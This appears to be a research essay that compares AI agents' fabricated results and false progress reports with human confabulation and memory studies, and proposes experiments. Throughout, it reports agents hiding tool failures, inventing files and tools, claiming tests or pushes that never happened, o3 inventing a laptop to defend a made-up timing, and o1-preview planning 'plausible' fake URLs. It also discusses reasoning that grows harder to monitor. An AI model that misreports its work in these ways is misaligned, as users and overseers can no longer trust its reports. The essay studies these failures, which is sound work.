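Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where models repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. An agent that says it can't find the fault gets the same score as one that submits a useless repair. Their argument also applies to agents that can search the web, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting that it found nothing.

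Scoring explains why inventions persist, but they begin in a model's initial training. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will make errors after this training even if every training text is true. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

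### Objections to the scoring argument

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes what a perfect score-maximiser would do. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model with a penalty and another without to see which invented more. Developers also don't have to train models with the scoring rules that published tests use. For example, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting it couldn't do impossible tasks.

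A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its own scoring rule gives the model a reason to be careful but no information about how often it succeeds. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same limit in people.

The categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too crude for agents. An agent that reads two of three files can report what it found and name the one it couldn't open. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete, but consider them better than only two.

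### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a version of this proposal on 12 saved versions of four small open models. The prompt stated a threshold t and a scoring rule under which answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of trivia questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

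The stakes themselves hardly mattered. With that line in place, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models still barely responded to the threshold, which suggests that poor knowledge of their own accuracy was not the only problem.

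Koriat and Goldsmith's students responded to both the freedom to withhold answers and the size of the penalty, but Moon's models responded almost entirely to the wording that let them decline. The models also probably declined too often, since they got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them.

Larger models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai's group, four leading models declined more questions as the confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by answering nothing. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the prompt told it to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

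Training might make models more responsive. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that trained a model with randomly varied penalties, but the model's error rate did not change with them. The paper's own method changes the targets on a schedule during training, and a single model learned to behave differently at different targets. A model that Moon trained on two thresholds, however, did not consistently follow thresholds that were not used in training.

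Unlike a stated penalty, one that isn't given to the model can't affect an answer while the model is writing it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), for example, deducts four points for each wrong answer from products that answer questions using a collection of documents, but doesn't give them the rule. Its penalty can affect later answers only if developers use the scores to train or choose their models.

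### Broken tools and missing files

These tests used short factual questions, while the experiments in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* are closer to an agent's usual work. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made each one impossible to do as asked. The users made ordinary requests and never encouraged the agent to pretend.

The table shows what the researchers counted in each of the five types of task, and the average over the 11 models. An agent counted as honest if it disclosed the problem or said where its answer really came from.

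| What was wrong | What the agent did | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file were broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file was incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant | Answered without reporting this | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
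| | Made up the file and saved it as genuine | 22.3% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report that the download had failed | 60.7% |
| | Made up the file and saved it as genuine | 45.0% |

In one case, an agent could not find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. When agents hid a failed download and the next task depended on the file's contents, they nearly always made up an answer to that task too.

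The models differed greatly. With broken reading tools, GPT-4.1 hid the failure in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. Llama 3.1 405B used the similarly named file in 2.5% of tasks and GLM-4.5 in 90%. GPT-5 hid 72.5% of failed downloads when the file existed and none when it did not. It often wrote a substitute file but usually labelled it as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

The results measure concealment better than invention, because an agent that found the right answer on the web but didn't mention the broken tool counts the same as one that guessed. The figures for made-up files are the clearest evidence of fabrication. "Deception" here means that the final report implies success when the log records a failure, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

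### Removing the required format

Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one choice from a list. This resembles forced reporting, because the agent has to break a rule to say that it couldn't open the file. The researchers therefore removed this requirement for three of the models, and separately tested three other changes on the same models. The table shows how often the agents hid the problem before and after each change. The last row also counts cases where an agent used the similarly named file without saying so.

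| Change to the request | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Removed the task that followed the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Removed hints about the file's contents | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Added an instruction to report problems and not guess | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

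Removing the format had a large effect on all three models, in the direction we would expect from the experiments on people. GPT-5.2 showed a similar effect on the questions about missing charts, but GPT-5.1 did not.

A fixed format may also simply prevent agents from reporting a failure, without making them more likely to guess, because an agent that can only choose A, B, C or D has no room to mention a problem. Researchers could test this by keeping the format and adding an option such as "E: I could not read the file". If agents chose it, the original format had mostly kept them from reporting the problem. Results from Moon and from Sethi and colleagues suggest that many would choose it. The agents in Sethi and colleagues' study became much more honest when they had to state whether retrieval had succeeded.

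Pressure to respond therefore meets the first two conditions for a measurable analogue, because researchers have varied it and agents gave fewer unsupported answers when they had an acceptable way not to answer. We can't tell whether it meets the third condition until an experiment separates guessing from having no way to object.

More surprisingly, agents didn't invent fewer files when the follow-up task was removed. The share of tasks with a made-up file stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek and rose from 51.3% to 56.3% for Kimi-K2 and from 40.0% to 46.3% for GLM-4.5. If agents invented files to get on with the next step, they should have invented fewer when there was no next step, so the next step doesn't explain why they made up files. The request for a file seems to have been enough, though the next step may have distracted agents from reporting the failed download.

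None of these experiments tested the later part of forced confabulation, in which people come to believe what they were forced to invent. To test this, a researcher could require an agent to name the author of an unreadable file, reply either "That's right" or "O.K.", give it unrelated work, and then have it list the facts it had read in the file. If the agent listed the invented author more often after "That's right" than after "O.K.", it would resemble Zaragoza's witnesses much more closely. Because an agent can reasonably treat a user's "That's right" as evidence, the researcher would also need a version in which the confirmation came from someone who could not have seen the file.

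### Training that rewards the use of tools

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training makes models invent tools.

The researchers wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld the tool. In one version, the model had no tools, and the user might ask it to use get_restaurant_address. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the same tool-use tasks with the same reward. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before acting.

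| Training | Invented a tool when it had none | Misused or invented a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Rewarded, without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Rewarded, with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

After the training, the model's score on a standard test of instruction following fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so a decline in that ability does not fully explain why it invented tools more often. Training it on school mathematics problems, with no practice using tools, also made it invent tools more often.

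Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is linked more closely to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the model that wrote out its reasoning also learned the tool-use tasks much better, so some of its extra inventions could come from more successful training, regardless of the method.

The paper's tests of models with an optional reasoning mode support the same conclusion. When the models had no tools, switching reasoning on raised the rate of invention only from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the larger Qwen3-32B. The increase was sometimes larger when an irrelevant tool was available, from 36.2% to 56.8% in Qwen3-8B. But trying to use an available tool for the wrong task, such as a calculator to find the weather, is a poor choice of tool rather than an invention.

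These results seem to conflict with those of Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated more when they could not write out their reasoning. But Kaynar and colleagues did not change the models' training, and they gave the models faulty results to examine, while Yin and colleagues' models had no result to examine. Reasoning might make models less likely to fabricate when a result is faulty, while the training that develops reasoning might make them more likely to fabricate when there is no result.

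Changing what the training favours can also reduce invention. Yin and colleagues took the model that invented tools in 90.2% of cases and trained it on pairs of responses. The preferred response in each pair admitted that a tool was missing or, if the tool was available, used it. The rate of invention fell to 55.8%, but the score on tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model to use only the tools provided lowered the rate only to 87.5%.

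This supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because training can make the same model more or less likely to report that it lacks something. But the second round of training also included examples of honest replies, so it changed more than the reward. A direct test would train copies of one agent on the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks and vary only the points for reporting failure. If inventions became rarer as those points increased, the reward would be a measurable counterpart to the payments in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment.

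### Pressure during a task

Training rewards affect an agent by changing the model's weights, but an agent can also come under pressure during a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) made tasks longer and tools less reliable. Agents planning trips then broke more of the user's requirements, though their itineraries could still look workable. These tasks were also harder, so the agents may have made more mistakes because of the difficulty rather than the pressure. The experiment also measured broken requirements rather than inventions.

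*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside the models that appears as an agent nears its final submission. The pattern favours answers that look complete but leave some requirements unmet. Altering this activity changed the agents' behaviour, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation would be. The paper calls the pattern "late-stage pressure", but that name is an interpretation, and it notes that agents may also submit too early because of planning mistakes, missing evidence or tool errors.

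*MemeEconomy* (2026) tests the effect of stakes most directly, using a simulation in which agents try to earn points called karma. Raising the target increased the study's measure of harmful behaviour by an average of 9.3 percentage points across three models. When agents were also told that they would be removed if they missed the target, the increase was 29.3 points. Adding a history of losses and language that blamed the agent had no further effect. A threat in the prompt can therefore change what agents do, but these results concern harmful behaviour rather than invented resources. The same method could test fabrication if agents had to cite files, some of which were missing.

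### A reward is not a wish

A training reward is a number that software uses to adjust a model's weights. By the time an agent works for a user, only the reward's effects on those weights remain. The people in the psychic experiment, however, could consider each prediction and prefer it to come true while they were trying to remember its source. Their results therefore don't show that a trained agent "wants" to succeed and so sees what it hopes to see.

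A closer human comparison would be a student who has spent years taking exams that don't penalize wrong answers and now answers every question out of habit, even when no one is marking. Kalai and colleagues similarly describe models as always taking a test. This habit doesn't depend on hoping for a particular answer.

An agent that invents results out of a habit of answering should fill a gap with whatever seems most likely, while one acting on a wish should favour the welcome result. Suppose an agent has to report a test result from a missing file. Half the users say they hope the program passed, and the other half say they hope it failed, because a failure would confirm a fault they are trying to find. If the agent invents "passed" equally often for both groups, it is following habit or expectation. If its answer changes with the user's hope, it may be acting on something more like a wish,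 although it might only be trying to please the user.

To rule that out, an experiment would have to make the hope come from the agent's own task. For example, one version could let the agent stop early if the program had passed, and the other could let it stop early if the program had failed, while the user expressed no preference. Researchers could adapt the psychic experiment in the same way, by giving the agent reports from a reliable and an unreliable log and later asking which log each result came from. None of the experiments on agents described here varied which answer would be welcome while keeping everything else the same, so they did not test whether agents make wishful source errors.

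## Do agents report planned actions as completed ones?

An agent can report a test it never ran, even if nothing depends on the result. It may have planned to run the test, turned to something else, and later described the plan as though it had carried it out. People make the same mistake when they believe they locked a door or took their medicine but only meant to. Psychologists study it by having people perform some simple actions and imagine others, then asking which ones they performed.

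### Did I do it, or only imagine it?

In 1984, Anderson compared people's memories of tracing a pattern, imagining that they traced it, and just looking at it. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) reports that people confused imagined tracing with real tracing more than they confused looking with tracing. Looking at a pattern also makes it familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Imagining the movement seems to leave a memory similar to that of making it.

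Repeated imagining makes the confusion worse, according to two experiments in Goff and Roediger's *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998). People first heard short instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others and only listened to the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions one, three or five times. Finally, they had to say which actions were from the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

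The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly said they had performed it in the first. This happened even with actions that had not been mentioned in the first session. Psychologists call the effect imagination inflation.

Some of this may be response bias. Thomas and Bulevich, in *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults* (2006), note that repeated imagining increases correct claims of having done something as well as false ones. But bias probably doesn't explain all of it, because in their experiment with 108 people, repeated imagining also made people worse at recognising which actions belonged to the first session.

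Saying that you did something can have a similar effect. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues (2022) tested 30 students with 24 actions, such as crossing their arms. The students watched the experimenter do each action, then performed eight, imagined eight and neither performed nor imagined the other eight. Later, each student had to say "I did" ten times about one action they had only imagined, and "I did not" ten times about one they had performed.

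When the students then sorted the actions by what they had done in the first task, 16 of the 30 put the falsely claimed action among those they had performed, but none put the falsely denied action among those they had only imagined. The session took about half an hour, so some students may have sorted the card by what they had just been saying instead of what they remembered. Still, the instructions were the same for both cards, and only the false claim had an effect.

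### Why an intention resembles an action

Imagining an action and intending to do it are different but overlap. Koriat, Ben Zur and Nussbaum (1990) found that people remembered a set of tasks better when they expected to perform them than when they expected to recite them, regardless of which they then had to do. The researchers suggested that people who expect to perform a task may picture themselves doing it.

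If planning an action involves imagining it, someone who means to lock the door has already pictured turning the key. Their memory of the intention then has some of the same visual detail and sense of movement as a memory of the action. Remembering the mental effort of imagining might help them tell the two apart, but picturing yourself locking your own front door takes almost no effort. Thomas and Bulevich cite some direct evidence about plans, from studies in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones telling performed, imagined and planned actions apart.

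An agent has an advantage here, because a command it ran leaves a tool call and a result in the context window, while a plan leaves only a sentence such as "Next I'll run the tests". An agent that checks for the tool call and result should rarely confuse a planned action with a completed one, at least until the earlier steps are replaced by a summary that mixes plans with facts.

### Comparing plans, actions and reports

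Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for signs of this confusion in ordinary programming work. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. For each session, they compared what the agent said it would do, what it did according to the log, and what it said in its final message.

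On average, an agent's report mentioned 9.4% of its actions. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Reports left out slightly more (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The figure of one in eleven mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if the agent reported honestly. A claim such as "I updated all the handlers" would be matched to only one action even if it described twenty.

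### The repair index

The second result bears more directly on plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading, writing and executing (running commands, tests or builds). Each record then became a sequence of types. They measured how well a report R fits another sequence X:

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. |R| is the number of steps in the report. The repair index is the report's fit with the plan P minus its fit with the log L:

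Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports having done all three. The report's fit to the plan is 3/3 and its fit to the log is 2/3, so the index is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the agent had reported only the reading and editing, both fits would be 1 and the index would be 0.

The researchers also measured how far each agent departed from its plan:

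Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

This score is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. In the example it is 0.33. The average was 0.36. Departing from the plan did not make the developer any more likely to change the agent's code later.

Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions for which the repair index could be calculated, its median was 0 and it was positive in 38.7%. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Accounting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this relationship. In the sessions with the greatest departures, reports typically resembled the plan more than the log.

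### How much of the correlation is real?

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan. Any part of the report that fits the plan must then fit the log too, so the index cannot be above 0. More generally, each planned step missing from the log allows the report to match at most one more step in the plan than in the log. This gives an upper limit:

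Rep ≤ Div × |P| / |R|

With the study's medians of six planned steps and four claims, the index can't exceed 0.25 when one planned step is missing, or 0.5 when two are. This limit rises as the agent departs from its plan, so some correlation would probably appear even if the reports had nothing to do with the plans. Pairing each session's plan and log with a report from a different session and recalculating the correlation could show how much. Only the difference between the two correlations would be evidence that agents' reports follow their plans.

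The six types also hide important differences. In one session, the log recorded text searches of the test files as "executing" because the agent used a command to make them. If that agent had planned to run the tests and then falsely reported doing so, the searches would have counted as carrying out the plan, and the index would not have reflected the false report. An honest report can also be scored as a false one. If an agent plans to search some files, does so with a command and honestly says so, the plan and the report may both count as "reading" and the log as "executing". In a session with only that step, the honest report would get the highest possible repair index, 1. Long logs usually contain some of every common type, so this problem should mainly affect short sessions.

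Even if reports do resemble plans, the cause need not be a memory error. The agent writes both in response to the user's request, and a good summary often follows the order of the request and leaves out the detours. A builder who planned to fix the roof and then the gutters might describe the work in that order after doing it the other way round, without misremembering anything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that their data can't show why the reports resemble the plans.

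### "All tests pass"

Individual claims are easier to interpret. The researchers checked 99 of them by hand against the logs, and the table shows the five examples they give. A push uploads changes to a shared copy of the project, and a pull request (PR) is a request for the project's maintainers to accept them.

| Claim in the report | What the log shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent read files and searched the test files, but ran no tests. | No |
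| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | The agent edited files and checked their status, but pushed nothing. | No |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent inspected an automated build and read some files, but created no pull request. | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The agent merged, edited, committed and pushed the changes. | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The agent posted a review comment. | Yes |

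Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't regard the unsupported claims as wholly invented, because the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described. The claims are still fabrications as the term is used here, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent believed.

These examples are the study's best evidence that agents report actions they did not take. But they compare each claim with the log, not the plan, so they don't show whether the agent had intended to run the tests or push the changes. An agent that never thought about the tests might also write "All tests pass", simply because reports on finished programming work often contain that sentence.

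The study can't say how common such claims are. A model judged 35.3% of all claims to be unsupported, but it often disagreed with the person who checked the sample. The two gave the same verdict on 56% of the 99 claims. Given how often each of them answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

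κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

A kappa of 0.185 is very low, since 1 would mean perfect agreement. The model accepted 67% of the sampled claims, while the person accepted only 36%. The true rate of unsupported claims may therefore be well above 35.3%, and the researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. The sample can't provide a better estimate, because they chose its 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports.

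### Summaries of work that failed

A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 avoids some of these problems by starting with work that is known to have failed. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. The test has three steps:

1. Anthropic takes a record of a coding session from an earlier training run. It contains clear signs of failure, such as tests that don't pass or a requested feature that the agent never built.
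2. It puts the record into the context window of the model under test, as though that model had done the work.
3. It adds a message asking for a summary, either a status report or a description for a pull request. Some versions are neutral, and others begin "Looks like you did a great job!"

A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't tell the user about the failures. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Opus 4.8 gave them much less often. Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models in the test.

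These rates don't apply to everyday work. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, so the records may make other models more likely to do the same. But the records are shorter than those of real sessions with similar failures, which might make the failures easier to notice. Anthropic expects the ranking of the models to hold in ordinary use, but doesn't claim this for the rates.

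A model that leaves out a failed test is not necessarily reporting a plan as a completed action. The missing feature comes closest, if the record contains an intention to build it and the summary implies that it exists. Even then, the evidence of failure is in the context window, so the model hasn't lost the information as a forgetful person might. It may have overlooked the failure, or noticed it and left it out.

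The same document lists examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers in Anthropic's own work. In one, it said it had tested something end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security problem, based on a test it had not run.

A model can also claim to have done something it didn't do when there was no plan or half-finished work. Anthropic gave models 500 requests to run code, read a file or query a database, but provided no tools. Mythos 5 led the user to believe it had used a tool, and made up the output, in 13% of cases, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5%. Anthropic had selected these requests because an older model, Opus 4.6, failed on them, so they are harder than usual. The results still show that a request alone is sometimes enough to produce a false report of an action, so any study of plans has to separate their effect from the effect of the request.

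### An experiment that varies the plan

None of these studies varied the agents' plans, so they don't meet even the first condition for a measurable analogue. An experiment could give each agent a fault to repair and a set of tests to run afterwards, and vary the plan it writes. A third of the agents would write no plan, a third would write one line saying that they will run the tests, and a third would write out the exact command, the tests it covers and the output they expect. After the repair, the software would silently prevent half of the agents from running the tests, for example by moving them to an unrelated job before they could start. Every agent would later write a report.

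If plans affect agents as imagined actions affect people, the agents with the fullest plans should most often claim to have run tests that they never ran. To measure response bias, the experiment also needs agents that did run the tests. Suppose fuller plans raised false claims from 10% to 30% and true claims from 90% to 98%. False claims would triple, but d′, which measures how well the agents can tell whether they ran the tests, would barely change (from 2.56 to 2.58). The agents would only have become more willing to say that they ran them.

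Two more comparisons would help rule out other explanations. Some agents could read an equally detailed description of the tests in the project's documentation instead of writing a plan. If they made as many false claims as the agents that wrote plans, the cause would be the amount of text about testing rather than the intention to test. The researchers could also ask each agent, after its report, "Did you run the tests, or only plan to?" An agent that wrote "All tests pass" but now says it only planned to run them can tell the two apart when asked, so its report was careless or misleading. If agents still say they ran the tests, and do so more often after fuller plans, their mistake would be much closer to the human error. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with the earlier steps replaced by a summary, to see whether agents make the mistake more often without a record of what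 they did.

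## Does the model know that the resource does not exist?

An agent that writes "All tests pass" without running any tests may have lost track of what it did, or it may have registered that it ran no tests and written the sentence anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, but only the first could be confabulation, because nearly every definition of that word excludes an intent to deceive. Fotopoulou's definition, which Bernecker quotes, refers to false memories "produced without conscious knowledge of their falsehood". If agents usually register that a file is missing and describe its contents anyway, research on confabulating patients is a poor guide to the cause.

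A model can be said to "know" that a file is missing if its context window contains an error message, if its internal activity registers the error, or if this activity affects what it writes. None of these is enough for deception, which also requires the agent to write the false report in order to mislead the user. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, an error message in a log doesn't show that the model took it into account.

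### Deception or indifference?

The upward-deception experiments counted any report that implied success after a recorded failure as deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a stricter standard, comparing what a model states under pressure with the belief it reports without pressure. It classifies a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and as a mistake if it is false but matches the belief.

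By this measure, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Anthropic has since run the test on its 2026 models, and Claude Opus 5 kept to its belief in 95% of cases and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 85%. The test uses situations designed to elicit lies, so we can't tell from these figures what share of invented files are lies.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* that a language model produces bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or mistakes about what it perceived. "Soft" bullshit is any speech produced without concern for truth, while "hard" bullshit also misleads the audience about what the speaker is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its developers built it to write convincing text.

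Agents invent less often when they have evidence that something is missing, so they aren't completely indifferent to whether it exists. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, agents were much less likely to act when a record was missing, but they sometimes still did.

### Is confabulation always false?

*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) defines confabulation without requiring it to be false. In this view, remembering always involves some construction, and whether it counts as confabulation depends on whether the process is reliable, meaning it tends to produce mostly accurate results under normal conditions.

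| | Accurate result | Inaccurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable process | Successful remembering | Misremembering |
| Unreliable process | Confabulation that happens to be true | Ordinary confabulation |

This would also apply to models when they give repository addresses. Without a web search, the models that Spira and colleagues tested nearly always gave the right address for famous old projects and usually gave a wrong one for recent projects. A wrong address for a famous project would then be misremembering, while a right address for a recent project would be a confabulation if the model had guessed it.

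It is hard to decide what counts as the process. Recalling a project's owner from the weights is very reliable for some projects and almost useless for others, and the definition doesn't settle which projects to include. "Normal conditions" are also hard to specify when people publish new projects every day.

Michaelian also separates clinical confabulation from errors about sources. In "lost in the mall" experiments, people imagine a childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, and some later take it for a memory. Their imagination worked properly, but they were mistaken about where the scene came from. A patient known as SD, by contrast, was trying to remember the previous day when he said he had won a race and received "a piece of meat which was put on my right knee". He had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. Michaelian attributes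 SD's error to the process that constructs memories, though a failure to check the result may have made it worse.

An agent that writes down a guess and later treats it as a finding is more like the people in the shopping-centre experiments than like SD. An agent that follows somebody else's false text differs from both. Michaelian describes a person who reads an inaccurate diary and mistakes its contents for their own memories. Michaelian calls this relearning instead of confabulation because the person contributes nothing to the false memory. The agents that took the name react-codeshift from a skill file were in much the same position.

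Bernecker distinguishes memory from confabulation by its cause rather than its reliability. A genuine memory depends on the earlier experience, so that a different experience would have produced a different memory, whereas a confabulation lacks this connection. Michaelian had already pointed out that some causal connections are not enough for remembering. Suppose a man sees a car accident but stores no memory of it. The resulting roadblock sends him past a hypnotist, who happens to implant a memory of just such an accident. He isn't remembering the accident, even though it caused the memory and the memory is accurate.

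Researchers can test Bernecker's condition directly in agents by changing a number in a file and checking whether the number in the agent's report changes too. If it doesn't, the reported number did not come from the file, even if it happens to be right.

### Defending an invention

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in these conversations but often claimed that it had. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, a user asked o3 how it had timed a program, and it replied that it had measured the time outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers in. It said the machine was a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, gave the versions of macOS and Python, and added that no other heavy programs had been running. Transluce found that o3-mini and o1 also invented actions.

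Some patients respond to questions in a similar way. MG, the patient with the invented friend, had a ready explanation for why he was due for a brain scan. Bernecker notes that patients often persist in their confabulations when faced with contrary evidence.

The details about SD's race and knee came from his own life, though, whereas o3 never had a laptop. Its answer resembles the notes that programmers attach to published timings, and the model probably learned to write such answers from those notes.

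A liar would also add details when questioned, so we can't tell from o3's defence whether it was confabulating. The model may not have had a record of how it produced the first answer, because programs often delete a model's reasoning once the user replies. In that case, "Where did you run it?" works like a leading question about a car crash, because it implies that a run took place. The model could have invented the laptop in response to the question, rather than to cover up its earlier invention.

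Other models withdraw their claims when challenged. Fable 5 admitted that it had made up its description of a script. But a model trained to be agreeable might withdraw a true statement just as readily, so the admission doesn't show that Fable 5 had registered the invention when it wrote the description. Researchers would have to challenge true statements as well and compare how often the model withdraws true and invented ones. Without that comparison, neither a defence nor an admission is good evidence of what the model registered at the time.

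### What models write before they answer

Written reasoning comes before the answer, so it can show what the model took into account. In 2024, OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*. The model had no access to web pages. It wrote in its reasoning that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", according to Futurism.

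This is strong evidence against confabulation, because the model wrote down the problem and then planned around it. It is weaker evidence of a lie, because the quoted lines don't mention what the user would believe. The reasoning also called for "actual or plausible links", as though either would do, which comes close to what Frankfurt meant by indifference to truth.

Halstead and Westover found what they call intentional deception in the reasoning of o3-mini. In their example, a user asks for the result of some code, says that correctness really matters, and tells the model to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When the model can't do such a task, it sometimes claims that it did. Halstead and Westover suggest that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, could cause this, but they also propose other explanations.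 They picked requests that bring out the behaviour, so their examples don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* looked at agents in less contrived conditions, in the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI Digest gives agents their own computers. AI Digest ran 16 models there for dozens to hundreds of hours and never noticed one writing down an intention to lie and then lying. It did find many false statements that made the agents look good, but it doesn't call them lies because it can't tell what the agents intended.

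The agents may have had an intention they didn't write down, because a model can leave out something that affected its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The formula was the only change, so it must have affected the answer.

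Such omissions may become more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A note such as "I can't open this file" is still informative when it appears, but readers can infer less from its absence in a newer model's output than in an older one's.

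### Reading a model's internal activity

Internal activity can contain information that a model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to turn this activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into readable text:

1. One copy of the model receives the activity at a single token and describes it in a few short paragraphs.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
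3. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the second copy is necessary. Nobody knows in advance what a given pattern of activity means, so researchers can't check a description directly. They measure the reconstruction instead:

FVE = 1 − L/V

L is the average squared difference between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones, and V is the average squared difference between the original numbers and their mean. The fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the mean. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

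Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result. The user asked it to calculate a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that the user couldn't see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

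The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which estimates how much each part of the model's internal activity contributes to an answer, supported this. Activity representing "ends in 91" came from the original question and had more influence on the answer than activity representing "ends in 92", which came from the tool.

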